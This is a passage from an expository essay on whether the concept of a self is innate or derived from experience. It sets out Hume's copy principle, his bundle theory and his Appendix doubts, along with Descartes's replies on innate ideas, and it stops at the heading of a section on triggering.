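# Rationalist Replies to Hume on the Self: Is the Concept of a Self Triggered by Experience or Derived from It?

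## The question: where does the concept of a self come from?

The concept of a self is the concept a person uses in thinking "I". Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about how people come to have it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) argued that no experience presents a self, and concluded that we have no idea of the self as philosophers describe it. Other philosophers, whom historians usually call rationalists, agree that experience can't supply the concept but think we plainly have it. They conclude that it must come from the mind's own nature, and that experience only brings it into use.

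Suppose a woman sees a red door and a moment later hears a bell. She takes it for granted that the same "I" saw the door and heard the bell, yet neither the red nor the ringing looks or sounds like an owner of experiences. If she turns her attention inward, she may notice that the bell startled her, but being startled is another experience that seems to need someone who has it. Where did she get the concept of that someone? She may have found it in her experience, in a way that is hard to describe, or it may have been in her all along. She may also have less of a concept than she supposes.

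### The terms

Hume and the rationalists mean different things by "idea". In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. An *impression* is a vivid present experience, whether a sensation, a passion or an emotion. An *idea* is a fainter content that we use in thinking. The red we see in sunshine is an impression, and the red we picture in the dark is an idea. Hume holds that every simple idea is a copy of an impression that resembles it, so nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted it. René Descartes and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the two earliest rationalists discussed here, use "idea" more broadly. For them an idea need not be an image, and it may be a disposition to think something as well as an actual thought.

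Most of what these authors call ideas are now called *concepts*. A concept is what a person needs to think of something as a certain kind of thing. Somebody with the concept of grass can believe that grass is green, doubt that it is edible and hope that it will grow. In *The Case for Innate Concepts*, Carruthers (1992) contrasts this with the ability of pigeons that learn to peck at a photograph only if it shows a human being. The pigeons can tell the photographs apart, but Carruthers doubts that they have a concept that could enter into beliefs, because they use the ability only to peck. Similarly, a creature may be able to feel pain without having the concepts it would need to think "I am in pain".

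*Reflection* is the mind's attention to its own states and activities. We hear a siren with the outer senses, and we notice by reflection that it annoys us. Hume uses the word more narrowly. In *Division of the subject*, he reserves "impressions of reflexion" for the passions and desires that ideas stir up in us, such as the fear that comes with remembering a pain. In the wider sense, reflection is a kind of experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004), critics of empiricism tend to overlook this and argue as if experience meant the five senses alone. This would be a serious oversight in the case of the self, because hardly anyone expects to see or hear a self, and the serious disagreement is over what people find when they attend to their own minds.

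A *derived* concept is one whose content comes from experience, either directly or by our combining what experience supplies. Hume had never seen a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, but he could imagine one by combining things he had seen. A *triggered* concept is one that experience causes us to use or become aware of, without supplying its content. Rationalists often take their examples from geometry. A child looks at a chalk triangle with wobbly sides and begins to think about a triangle with perfectly straight sides, which no chalk triangle has. If the rationalists are right, the drawing prompts the child's thought without supplying its content. How triggering differs from learning is disputed.

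An *innate* concept is part of the mind's nature and is not learned. It need not be present or conscious at birth, just as adult teeth are not visible in a newborn. *Nativism* is the view that some concepts or knowledge are innate.

### Two senses of "self"

"Self" can mean two things, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other. The *minimal self* is the subject of the experiences occurring now, however long it lasts and whatever it is made of. Gallagher's *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000) defines it in nearly this way, as a consciousness of oneself as the immediate subject of experience, "unextended in time". The *lasting self* is one simple thing that has a person's experiences and stays the same through them. Unlike what Gallagher calls the narrative self, which consists in the stories that we and others tell about our past and future, a lasting self would exist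 even if nobody told any stories.

If the red door is still in view when the bell rings, the woman needs only the concept of a minimal self to count both experiences as hers. If she also thinks that she is the same person who painted the door ten years ago, she is thinking of something that lasts. If she takes that thing to be simple and unchanging, she has the concept of a lasting self.

Hume's best-known argument counts against a lasting self but not a minimal one. In *Of personal identity*, he reasons that an impression of the self would have to continue unchanged through a person's whole life, because that is how the self is supposed to exist, and he points out that no impression does so. This doesn't affect a philosopher who claims only that this pain, now, has a subject, since that claim doesn't require a permanent impression. But Hume also reports that when he looks inward, he finds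 heat or cold, love or hatred, and never anything except a perception. If everyone's inner search ends that way, there is no impression of the minimal self either.

Rationalists can make the opposite mistake. Someone may be convinced that a thought cannot occur without a thinker. Even if that is right, it shows only that the present thought has a thinker. It leaves open whether the next thought has the same thinker, and whether that thinker is simple.

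### Three claims that cannot all be true

The whole dispute can be set out as a choice among three claims:

1. We have a coherent concept of the self.
2. Every coherent concept is derived from experience.
3. Experience does not supply the concept of the self.

Each of these claims has some support. People often think about themselves, and those thoughts seem to them to make sense. Hume observes that people born blind have no idea of colour, which suggests that concepts depend on experience for their content. When people introspect, they seem to find moods, pains and thoughts, but nothing further that has them.

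Any two of the claims rule out the third. If we have the concept of the self and every coherent concept is derived from experience, then experience must supply it. If every coherent concept is derived from experience and experience does not supply this one, then we have no coherent concept of the self. And if we have the concept but experience does not supply it, then at least one coherent concept is not derived from experience. This reasoning holds only if experience counts as supplying a concept even when it supplies just the materials, as when we assemble the concept from remembered sensations. "Self" must also have the same sense throughout, because we could have a concept of the minimal self without experience supplying a concept of the lasting one.

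Hume gives up the claim that we have a coherent concept of the self, but only for the lasting self. In *Of personal identity*, he denies that we have any idea of self "after the manner it is here explain'd", that is, as something perfectly simple and perfectly the same over time. He then offers a substitute, the idea of a mind as a system of perceptions that cause and modify one another.

Rationalists keep the concept of a self and give up the claim that every coherent concept is derived from experience. Other philosophers hold that we do experience a self. Hume begins *Of personal identity* by saying that they "imagine we are every moment intimately conscious of what we call our Self". Their view threatens the rationalists as much as it threatens Hume, because if inner awareness does present a self, an innate concept is not needed to supply something missing from experience.

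It therefore helps to sort the authors by the claim each rejects, and to ask whether their reasons justify rejecting that particular claim. An author may also answer differently for different concepts of the self, for instance by holding that inner awareness supplies the concept of the minimal self while agreeing with Hume about the lasting self.

### The rationalist argument in general

The form of the rationalist argument is much older than the quarrel about the self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* traces it to Plato, who argued in the *Phaedo* that we cannot have got the notion of equality from looking at pairs of equal sticks. Applied to the self, it runs:

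1. We have the concept of a self.
2. The content of this concept exceeds anything that experience gives us, and anything that we could build from what experience gives us.
3. So the concept has some source other than experience.

To reach nativism, rationalists must also claim that this other source is the mind's own nature and that experience acts only as a trigger. They have explained what is inborn in very different ways. Plato thought that the soul acquired its knowledge before birth, Descartes thought that God placed certain ideas in us, and some present-day nativists appeal to natural selection.

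The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and Descartes defends a similar premise about the idea of God in two ways. He argues from excess that experience acquaints us with beings that have limited knowledge and power, and that no operation on the idea of a limited being will yield the idea of an infinite one. He also argues from priority that he could not recognise his own defects unless he already had the idea of a more perfect being to compare himself with. A rationalist can make both kinds of argument about the self. The argument from excess is that a run of passing experiences, however long, never adds up to one simple thing that has them. The argument from priority is that to notice that the pain and the sound are both mine, I must already be thinking of them as mine, so I cannot have got the concept by noticing this.

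Empiricists have a general answer to arguments from priority, which is that the mind needs an ability beforehand rather than a concept. We can see with two eyes without having a concept of binocular vision. Similarly, a mind might keep track of its own experiences, and act on them, before it had any concept of their owner. This answer is fair but incomplete, because the empiricist must still explain how a creature with the ability later acquires the concept.

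Hume disputes the first premise. People can use a word fluently with no clear idea behind it, so Hume tests a suspect philosophical term by asking which impression its supposed idea came from. If there is none, we should limit the idea to what experience supports. Descartes, for example, took the idea of a cause to be innate, but Hume traced it to the habit of expecting one event after another and concluded that it contains only constant conjunction and that feeling of expectation.

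So Hume and the rationalists agree that experience does not supply the concept of a lasting self, and neither side makes a mistake in logic. They disagree about whether we have better reason to believe that we have the concept or that all our concepts come from experience. Hume's principle is a generalisation from cases, and he admits an exception to it, a shade of blue that someone could imagine without ever having seen it. Such a generalisation is too weak to settle the matter alone against a serious counterexample. But to show that the self is a serious counterexample, the rationalist must say what the concept contains, not just point out that everybody says "I".

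How much an empiricist would lose by conceding that the concept of a self is innate depends on which concept is meant. Carruthers suggests that an empiricist can allow logical notions such as "and" and "or" to be innate, because they carry no information about the world. The concept of a minimal self is perhaps thin enough to be treated similarly, but the concept of one simple thing that persists through a whole life is not.

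Even if the rationalists proved that the concept of a self is innate, it might still apply to nothing. A critic of the early rationalists asked how they knew that our innate concepts were not like the wild growth that a farmer burns off a field before planting.

### Dates and labels

Descartes published the *Meditations* in 1641, almost a century before Hume's *Treatise*. In 1690 John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that all our ideas come from sensation or reflection. Leibniz replied in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue in which one speaker presents Locke's opinions and the other answers with Leibniz's. Leibniz finished it at about the time of Locke's death in 1704 but didn't publish it. Bennett explains in *Leibniz's New Essays* that this was partly because Leibniz had wanted to draw a response from Locke. The book appeared only in 1765, half a century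 after Leibniz's death and twenty-five years after the *Treatise*.

Descartes and Leibniz aimed their arguments at other opponents, so these count as replies to Hume only once a reader works out how they bear on his arguments. This takes some care, because neither philosopher ever faced Hume's demand to identify the impression from which the idea of the self comes.

Later authors did face it. The Welsh moral philosopher Richard Price published *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* in 1758. Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, published *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* in 1764 and *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* in 1785. Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* came out in 1781, with a second edition in 1787. All three wrote with Hume in mind. Kant had also read the *New Essays* when it first appeared, and Bennett reports that scholars regard this as decisive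 for his development. Leibniz's thought therefore entered the argument with Hume indirectly, through Kant.

The words "rationalist" and "empiricist" are later than most of these books. Vanzo (2014) finds in *From Empirics to Empiricists* that the notion of empiricism familiar from histories of philosophy arose in Germany in the 1780s and 1790s, during the first debates about Kant. Vanzo (2016) argues in *Empiricism and Rationalism in Nineteenth-Century Histories of Philosophy* that the story of two rival schools became standard in the English-speaking world between about 1895 and 1915.

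The labels "rationalist" and "empiricist" fit Reid and Kant especially badly. Textbooks often put Reid among the British empiricists, with Locke and Hume. Reid himself grouped Locke and Hume with Descartes, and rejected their shared view that we perceive external things by being aware of ideas in the mind. Vanzo found the words "rationalism" and "empiricism" in Reid's works only in a nineteenth-century editor's notes. Kant, whom textbooks place above both schools, considered his critical philosophy a particular kind of rationalism.

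Some present-day authors gladly call themselves rationalists. In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) defend what they call a rationalist account of where concepts come from, and complain that even the participants in the debate have misunderstood it. On the narrower question of the self, it is safest to use "rationalist" to mean only someone who holds that we have a coherent concept of the self and did not derive it from experience. Such a person may be an empiricist about nearly everything else.

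## Hume's case: no impression, so no such idea

### The copy principle

Hume's argument about the self relies on a principle that he defends with examples of colours, tastes and feelings. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, he first observes that ideas and impressions seem to match. When he shuts his eyes and thinks of his room, he pictures it just as he saw it. But he can't picture all the streets of Paris in their true proportions, though he has seen the city, and he can picture cities he has never seen. He therefore separates simple perceptions from complex ones ("perception" is his word for both impressions and ideas). The perception of an apple is complex because we can tell its colour, taste and smell apart, while the perception of its particular colour is simple because it has no such parts. Complex ideas can be new arrangements of old material, so they need not match anything we have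 experienced, but Hume thinks that simple ideas always match an impression.

According to the *copy principle*, simple ideas match impressions because they are copies of them. Hume offers two kinds of evidence for this. One is that the two regularly come in pairs. He goes through his simple ideas, finds a similar impression for each, and challenges anyone who disagrees to produce a simple idea that lacks one. Such a regular pairing can't be due to chance, so either the impressions depend on the ideas or the ideas depend on the impressions. Hume concludes that the ideas depend on the impressions, because the impressions come first. To give a child the idea of scarlet, for example, we show the child something scarlet, and nobody tries to produce the sensation by getting the child to think of the colour first.

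The other evidence comes from people who lack a sense. Those born blind have no ideas of colour, and those born deaf have none of sound. Hume repeats this argument in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) and adds that a blind man who gained his sight would also gain ideas of colour. He looks for similar cases among the feelings and suggests that a mild person cannot form an idea of lasting vengefulness. But he concedes that there are few or no people who have never felt, or cannot feel, a passion that belongs to their species. His argument has a gap where the self is concerned, because he has no group of people without inner awareness to compare with the rest of us.

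In the *Enquiry* Hume also argues that even very lofty ideas can be analysed into copied materials. He says we form the idea of God by reflecting on the goodness and wisdom in our own minds and increasing them without limit. Descartes had denied that any such operation could yield the idea of an infinite being, and Peter Millican, in the *Introduction* to an edition of the *Enquiry*, thinks Hume chose the example to oppose Descartes. Millican grants that a follower of Descartes could still insist that the idea is innate. But he argues that if copying accounts for all our other ideas, we have little reason to suppose that we also have a mysterious faculty of innate ideas.

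### A test for suspect words

Hume relies on the copy principle to test suspect philosophical terms by asking what impression, if any, the idea behind each term comes from. He trusts the test because impressions are vivid and hard to confuse with one another, unlike ideas, which are faint.

Hume isn't consistent about what follows if nobody can find an impression behind a term. In *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, his anonymous 1740 pamphlet promoting the *Treatise*, he concludes that the term is "altogether insignificant". In the *Enquiry*, he says only that the failure serves "to confirm our suspicion" that the term has no meaning. Millican finds a similar change in how Hume uses the principle: in the *Treatise* he uses it to dismiss a series of supposed ideas, including those of material substance and the simple self, but in the *Enquiry* he mostly uses it to clarify obscure ideas.

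Hume also thought the principle could clear up the old quarrel over innate ideas. In a note to the *Enquiry*, he complains that the philosophers who denied innate ideas had not defined their terms. If "innate" means natural, everything in the mind is innate. If it means present at birth, the dispute is frivolous, because it isn't worth asking when thinking begins. Hume proposes that it mean "copied from no precedent perception". On this definition, ideas are not innate but impressions are, because a pain or a fit of anger copies nothing. In the *Abstract*, he suggests that Locke and Nicolas Malebranche, a French follower of Descartes, could have agreed to this.

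In the note, Hume defines "innate" as "not copied", so his denial that ideas are innate only restates the copy principle and adds no new argument against nativism. The disagreement about the self remains under this definition. Rationalists think that we have a concept of the self and did not copy it from any perception, and Hume thinks that there is no such concept. He also can't refute them by pointing out that newborn babies don't think about themselves, since he agrees that it doesn't matter when we first begin to think.

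### The argument against a lasting self

*Of personal identity* is directed against philosophers who say that we feel the self and its continued existence at every moment, and that we are more certain of its simplicity and sameness than any proof could make us. Hume replies with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Every real idea comes from some one impression.
2. The self is supposed to stay exactly the same throughout a person's life, so an impression that gave us the idea of it would also have to stay the same throughout that life.
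3. No impression does this. Pain gives way to pleasure and grief to joy, and they never all exist at the same time.
4. So we have no idea of such a self.

The opening premise is stronger than the copy principle, which allows a complex idea to draw on several impressions. Hume says that we have a distinct idea of an object that stays the same without interruption, and he thinks that some perceptions are simple. One could object that we can combine these materials into the idea of something simple and unchanging. Hume could reply that this would be the idea of something like a steady musical note, whereas a self must also *have* perceptions. He finds no impression of anything's having a perception, a point he presses in his attack on the idea of substance.

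Hume's demand for an impression that lasts a lifetime is also odd, since we can look at a mountain for a minute and think of it as thousands of years old. The demand is fair against his chosen opponents, who claim to feel the same self at every moment and so should have a constant impression of it. But a rationalist who denies that the concept of a self comes from experience makes no such claim, so Hume has to rely on the copy principle itself to answer them.

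Hume also remarks in passing that the self is supposed to be the thing to which our impressions and ideas are related, and is not itself an impression. This remark may be more important than the numbered argument. Someone with a faint ringing in the ears that never stopped or changed from birth to death would have a constant impression, but it would be an impression of ringing, and we would still want to know who heard it. If the self is supposed to be the owner of impressions, no impression seems to be the right kind of thing to present it. Rationalists can accept this, because it supports their claim that experience doesn't supply the concept.

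Hume's report that he finds only perceptions when he looks inward is separate evidence, because it doesn't depend on the copy principle, but it comes from only one person. Hume allows, with some irony, that someone else may perceive "something simple and continu'd". In that case, he says, the two of them are made differently and he can't argue with that person any further. Some later philosophers replied that Hume had looked for the wrong thing.

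He also argues that perceptions don't need an owner. We can distinguish any perception from every other and think of it separately, so he concludes that it could exist separately, with nothing to support it. Hume illustrates this in the *Appendix* he added to the *Treatise* in late 1740 by imagining a mind simpler than an oyster's, with only one perception, such as hunger. He asks whether we conceive of anything in that mind except the hunger. If we don't, he says, adding more perceptions will never give us the notion of a self.

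The example is Hume's most direct challenge to the minimal self, because it concerns a single perception at a single time. Its force depends on how readers answer his question. Someone who finds that they can imagine hunger only as the hunger of some creature will say that the notion of a subject was there from the start. Hume would then have to show that this person is adding that notion out of habit.

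### The bundle view, and why we believe in more

If there is no owner, the perceptions must make up the mind by themselves. In *Of personal identity* Hume calls people "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". He compares the mind to a theatre in which perceptions come and go, but warns that the comparison is misleading, because we know of no stage or building, only the performances. In the *Abstract*, he specifies that perceptions compose the mind and do not belong to it. He thinks our idea of a mind is only an idea of particular perceptions, just as our idea of a peach is only an idea of a certain taste, colour, shape and so on.

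Swain, in *Personal Identity and the Skeptical System of Philosophy*, finds the word "bundle" somewhat misleading because it suggests a loose heap. Hume also describes the mind as a system of perceptions that produce, change and destroy one another. An impression produces an idea, the idea produces a desire, and each new thought displaces the last. He compares this system to a republic, which can replace its citizens and even its laws and still be the same republic. Similarly, a person can change in character without becoming someone else.

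Hume also explains why people think that something in them never changes. He thinks we really have an idea of an object that stays the same over time, and another of several different objects that follow one another and are closely related. These ideas are contrary, but thinking of either feels much the same, because the mind slides easily from one related thing to the next. So we mistake the series for a single thing. We call a ship the same ship after repairs have replaced much of its timber. We call an oak the same tree as the seedling it grew from, though no particle of the seedling remains. When a noise stops and starts again, we call it the same noise.

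Sometimes we notice the changes and still feel that the thing is the same. To justify this contradiction to ourselves, Hume says, we invent something hidden that doesn't change, and call it a soul, a self or a substance. He gives the same kind of explanation for our belief that the mind is simple. Perceptions that occur together and are closely related affect the imagination much as a single indivisible thing would, so we imagine a centre that holds them together.

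In the mind, resemblance and causation let thought pass easily from one perception to another. A memory resembles the remembered experience, so a mind that remembers a good deal contains many perceptions resembling earlier ones. Causes also connect perceptions far apart in time, as when the thought of a future pain worries us now. Memory reveals some of these chains of causes, and we extend them to periods we have forgotten. Hume asks who can say what they thought and did on 11 March 1719, and points out that people don't conclude from such forgetting that they were somebody else that day.

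According to Swain, when Hume calls the identity of a mind "fictitious", he means only that a mind lacks perfect identity, not that nobody lasts from one day to the next. A thing has perfect identity if it consists of exactly the same parts from one time to another. Plants, ships and republics lack it too, and we don't usually call them unreal. Swain reports that most Hume scholars now think Hume offers a positive account of an enduring self, though they disagree about whether it succeeds.

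Without this explanation, Hume's conclusion would be hard to believe, because he denies that we have an idea many people are sure they have. On his account, they have two legitimate ideas, one of something that stays the same and one of a series of related things, but they confuse the two and use a word that hides the confusion. A rationalist who starts from the premise that we have the concept of a lasting self must show that people aren't confused in this way.

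However, the explanation has a weak point. Millican (2024), in *Hume's View of Body, Mental Substance, and Personal Identity*, asks who is getting confused. Hume can say that the confusion is itself part of the bundle, a mistaken belief that follows a smooth succession of perceptions. But Millican points out that I am never tempted to count your perceptions as part of myself, because I am not aware of them. It seems that my perceptions must already be together in some way before I can mistake them for a single lasting thing.

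### Hume's second thoughts

In the *Appendix*, published less than two years after his original account, Hume says that the account had led him into a "labyrinth". He reviews his arguments against a simple, unchanging self and still finds the evidence for them sufficient. His trouble begins when he tries to explain what unites the perceptions he has separated. He can neither reconcile nor give up two principles. One is that any perceptions we can tell apart are separate things, each able to exist without the others. The other is that we never observe anything that really ties separate things together. He says there would be no difficulty if our perceptions belonged to something simple, or if we perceived a real connection among them.

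Readers are puzzled because these principles don't contradict each other. Two coins can be distinct without anyone perceiving a connection between them. Siakel, in *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections*, says that virtually every interpreter agrees that the principles are consistent. Something else in Hume's view must therefore be causing the trouble, but he doesn't make clear what. Millican quotes Don Garrett's 2011 remark that commentators have proposed well over two dozen explanations, and that none of them has simply endorsed anyone else's.

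Many commentators think Hume had noticed the difficulty of explaining how perceptions get into the same bundle. When he explains our belief in a lasting self, he assumes that the perceptions the imagination glides over are all in one mind. If he then says they are in one mind because the imagination glides over them, his explanation is circular.

Garrett's own proposal, as Millican summarises it, is more exact. Hume holds that perceptions are in the same mind only if the right causal relations hold among them. He also holds that one thing causes another only if it comes earlier, is next to it in time (and in place, if both have places), and belongs to a kind that regularly precedes things of the other kind. But most perceptions, such as tastes and passions, have no place. Suppose two people feel exactly similar pangs of thirst at the same moment, and an exactly similar wish for water follows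 in each. Each pang comes just before both wishes and is of the right kind to cause them. Nothing in Hume's account of causation pairs the first person's pang with that person's wish rather than the second person's. So causation can't sort these perceptions into two minds, as Hume's account of the mind requires.

In *Hume's self-doubts about personal identity*, Garrett (1981) argued that earlier explanations failed to identify a problem that should have worried Hume, but that Hume's account does contain a serious inconsistency. Swain disagrees that Hume found a new flaw in his account of the self. Swain thinks Hume is withdrawing his remark, from an earlier section of the *Treatise*, that theories of the mind, unlike theories of matter, need not involve contradictions. Hume came to see that we cannot perceive what ties a mind together, just as we cannot perceive what ties a cause to its effect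 or the successive stages of a table to one another. In each case, the regularities we observe may still justify us in believing that there is a connection.

Swain's interpretation explains why Hume mentions only principles that he had already used. But it fits less well with the tone of the passage. Hume calls his account "very defective" and says that he doesn't know how to correct his former opinions. This is strong language for taking back a remark about how theories of mind compare with theories of matter. Swain replies that the original account contained the defect, and that on Hume's principles every coherent account of the self must share it.

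Rationalists may welcome Hume's statement that a simple owner of perceptions would remove the difficulty. The statement doesn't show that such an owner exists or that we have an idea of one, but it is awkward for Hume. If it is meaningless to say that perceptions inhere in "something simple and individual", it is hard to see how he can know that such a thing would help. He may only be borrowing his opponents' language, though. The milder test of the *Enquiry* would cause him less trouble, because he could treat the idea as suspect and obscure without calling the words meaningless.

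Hume never returned to the problem in print. Millican finds only one later mention of personal identity, in the posthumous *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, where neither speaker treats change as a threat to the identity of a mind. Millican suggests that Hume may have given up the principles that made the subject so intractable in the *Treatise*.

### Is the copy principle strong enough?

The doubts in the *Appendix* don't undermine Hume's negative claim, but that claim can be no more secure than the copy principle, and Hume admits an exception to that principle. A man has seen every colour except one shade of blue. He looks at all the other shades of blue, arranged from darkest to lightest, and notices a gap where the missing shade should be, because the two shades on either side of it differ more than any other neighbouring shades do. Hume thinks the man could imagine the missing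 shade, and accepts that he would then have a simple idea without having had the corresponding impression. But Hume says the case is too unusual to justify changing the general rule.

In his *Introduction*, Millican suggests a way to limit the damage to the copy principle. Perhaps the mind can blend neighbouring ideas to make an intermediate one. If so, not every simple idea is a direct copy of an impression, but the materials of thought still come from impressions. This abandons the principle as Hume states it but keeps most of what he wants from it.

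The missing shade of blue doesn't help rationalists much as a model for the self. The man can imagine it because he has seen very similar blues and can tell from their order where it belongs. No series of perceptions leads to an owner of perceptions in this way, since a stronger or fainter feeling of warmth is still a feeling. But the example does show that the copy principle is not a necessary truth, and that Hume can accept an idea as genuine even when it fails his test. A rationalist can fairly ask why he doesn't accept the idea of the self on the same terms.

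Antony Flew and Jonathan Bennett made a related charge against Hume's method. Hume bases the copy principle on a survey of cases and invites opponents to refute it by producing an idea with no matching impression. When somebody offers the idea of a self, he answers that it can't be a real idea because it has no matching impression. If that answer is allowed, nobody could ever meet his challenge. A botanist might similarly conclude from many cases that orchids sprout only with the help of a fungus. If a grower then reported an orchid that sprouted without one, the botanist couldn't reply that the plant was therefore not an orchid.

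Garrett replies that Hume doesn't need to argue so badly. The copy principle is a well-supported generalisation, so it can give us reason to doubt a reported exception without ruling exceptions out. The botanist may reasonably suspect that the grower overlooked some fungus, and go and look. Similarly, if we already suspect that a term has no clear idea behind it, our failure to find an impression strengthens that suspicion, though it doesn't settle the matter alone.

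This is a good defence of the *Enquiry*, where Hume describes his test in almost these words. It is harder to reconcile with the *Abstract*, or with the sentence in *Of personal identity* where Hume moves directly from the lack of an impression to "consequently there is no such idea". But even there Hume has other grounds for suspicion: he finds no self when he looks for one, he can't see how a perception would belong to a self, and he can explain why people would believe in a lasting self even if they had no idea of it. His case is much stronger if we take these grounds together than if we treat the copy principle as a proof.

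How much the generalisation adds depends on whether the ideas Hume checked are a fair sample. Most of his examples are ideas of things we sense or feel, such as colours, tastes and passions, so it isn't surprising that people get these ideas by sensing and feeling. The idea of whatever does the sensing and feeling may come from the same source, but a survey of colours and tastes is weak evidence that it does.

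## Descartes: the idea of myself is innate

In the *Meditations*, Descartes says that the idea of myself, unlike ideas of heat or noise, comes from the mind's own nature. A few years later he extended the claim to every idea, which makes it harder to see what is special about the idea of the self.

### Three kinds of ideas

In the Third Meditation, Descartes sorts his ideas by where they seem to come from. He calls ideas *adventitious* if they seem to come from outside him, as when he hears a noise, sees the sun or feels a fire. *Innate* ideas seem to come from his own nature, such as his understanding of what a thing is, what truth is and what thought is. He makes up others, such as the ideas of sirens and hippogriffs. But he adds that, for all he yet knows, his ideas may all be adventitious, all innate or all made up.

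Later in the same Meditation he uses this division to find the source of his idea of God. That idea never came to him unexpectedly, as ideas of sensible things do. He didn't make it up either, because he can't add anything to it or take anything away. So he concludes that it must be innate, just as his idea of himself is.

This is a comparison, and Descartes gives no argument there for the half about the self. He takes that half to be more obvious and uses it to explain the other. His reasons for finding it obvious are in the Second Meditation.

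### A thinking thing, grasped without an image

In the Second Meditation Descartes supposes that his senses deceive him and that there are no bodies. He still can't doubt that he exists while he is thinking, so he asks what this "I" is. He says that to imagine something is to contemplate the shape or image of a body, so imagination can't tell him what he is if there are no bodies. He answers that he is a thinking thing, one that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, imagines and senses. He finds it too evident to need explaining that the same "I" does all of these.

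He then considers a piece of wax. As it melts, its smell, colour and shape change, but he judges that the same wax remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he concludes that we understand a physical object through an abstract, non-sensory idea, and that perception fills in the details. If he needs his intellect to grasp even the wax, he has no reason to expect an image of his own mind.

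Thomas Hobbes objected, much as Hume later would, that we have no idea of the soul and only infer that something inside the body makes it move and sense. Descartes printed the objection with the *Meditations* and replied that Hobbes had shown only that we have no *image* of the soul. Descartes also counted what we grasp by reasoning as an idea.

Descartes could say much the same to Hume, but the reply would be incomplete, because Hume was looking for more than a picture. His impressions include anger and grief, which have no shape, and he reports no feeling of a self either. To answer him, Descartes needs a kind of thinking that uses no copies of anything sensed or felt. He calls it pure understanding, and illustrates it in the Sixth Meditation with a figure of a thousand sides. We can't picture it clearly enough to tell it from a figure of ten thousand sides, but we understand the difference.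 Hume could answer, as he says in the *Treatise*, that we have no adequate idea of a number as large as a thousand, only a power to produce one from our idea of the decimal system. He could not easily say the same about the self, because he thinks we have no simpler ideas from which to produce it.

When a critic listed sensation, memory and imagination as the only kinds of perception, leaving out pure understanding, Descartes replied that anyone who accepts that list must think it impossible to know anything about God, the human soul or other incorporeal things. Hume accepts something close to the critic's list and draws a similar conclusion. Hume's failure to find an impression of the self therefore counts against Descartes only if we already agree that all thinking uses materials copied from impressions.

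### The argument that all ideas are innate

The critic was Henricus Regius, a professor of medicine at Utrecht who had enthusiastically supported Descartes's physics. Late in 1647 he published an anonymous broadsheet on the human mind. In one article he claimed that the mind needs no innate ideas because its faculty of thinking is enough. Descartes worried that readers would take Regius's opinions for his own, and answered in the *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet*, published early in 1648.

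Descartes says he and Regius disagree only in words, since he never meant that innate ideas were distinct from the faculty of thinking. He compares them to generosity, which is innate in some families, and to gout or stones, which are innate in others in the sense that babies are born with a disposition to get these diseases, though they don't suffer from them in the womb. Descartes also says he couldn't help laughing at the arguments another critic had collected to prove that unborn children have no actual knowledge of God. In *Quelques remarques sur l'innéisme dispositionnel chez Descartes et chez Leibniz*, Teixeira (2020) argues that Descartes already held the view of innate ideas as dispositions that historians usually credit to Leibniz.

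The comparison with gout explains what Descartes means, but it gives us no reason to believe him. Anyone who acquires an idea must have been able to acquire it, and Regius could say that this ability is all we are born with. Descartes therefore needs to show that the senses don't supply the content of our ideas. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Nothing reaches the mind from external objects through the senses except certain motions in the body.
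2. We do not conceive these motions, or the shapes they form, as they occur in the sense organs. So even our ideas of motion and shape are innate.
3. Ideas of pain, colour and sound do not resemble motions at all. So these ideas must be innate all the more.

When somebody looks at a tomato, for example, light presses on the eye and sets up motions in the nerves and brain, but nothing red travels along the nerves. The motions give the mind the *occasion* to form an idea of red at that moment, and the mind forms it by its own inborn power. Descartes leaves experience one other role, in our judgments that some of our ideas refer to things outside us. He also asks Regius how any motion, which is always particular, could produce the universal principle that things equal to a third thing are equal to each other.

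In *Descartes on the Innateness of All Ideas*, Gorham (2002) points out that Descartes also argued for this conclusion outside the quarrel, in a letter to his friend Marin Mersenne. He wrote there that all ideas involving no affirmation or denial are innate. Present-day readers may find this view strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, treats the concept of pain as a poor candidate for innateness because we experience pains, whereas we never experience a perfect triangle.

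### Is the self a special case?

If the idea of red and the feeling of toothache are innate, calling the idea of the self innate does little to set it apart. Hume could accept most of the argument from motions, since he calls impressions innate in his own sense of the word. Descartes is explaining how a motion in the brain leads to a felt pain, whereas Hume's copy principle is about how we later think of that pain. Hume would still ask what we have felt that the idea of the self could copy, and Descartes cannot answer him with the argument from motions.

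Gorham reports a distinction by Desmond Clarke, another historian of philosophy, between two senses in which an idea may be innate. In the first, the idea's content can't be reduced to whatever triggers it, as the idea of red can't be reduced to motions in the brain. In the second, the mind can acquire the idea by reflecting on its own intellectual abilities. The idea of the self seems to be innate in this second, stronger sense. A person born blind never has the occasion to form the idea of red, but any thought gives a person the occasion to think "I". If so, this explains why Hume could find nobody who lacks the idea of the self because they haven't had the right experience.

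But the stronger sense also brings Descartes close to the empiricists. Locke, too, traces some ideas to reflection, and he counts reflection as experience. Descartes's threefold division has no separate category for such ideas, and since they don't come from external things and he doesn't make them up, he has to call them innate. To disagree with Locke about more than the word "innate", he would have to show that the mind contributes something to the idea of a thinker that it could not notice in its own thinking. The Second Meditation doesn't show this, because when Descartes says it is evident that he is the one who doubts and wills, he seems to be reporting something he notices.

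Descartes makes a more promising argument about triangles in his reply to the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi. He says that we see a few strokes of ink as a man's face only because we already know what faces look like, and that we likewise couldn't recognise a triangle in an imperfect drawing unless we already had the idea of a true triangle. The rationalist's argument from priority about the self has the same form. However, we learned what faces look like by seeing them. So even if such an argument works for the self, it shows only that we had the idea before we recognised our experiences as ours, not how we first got it.

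### What does a trigger do?

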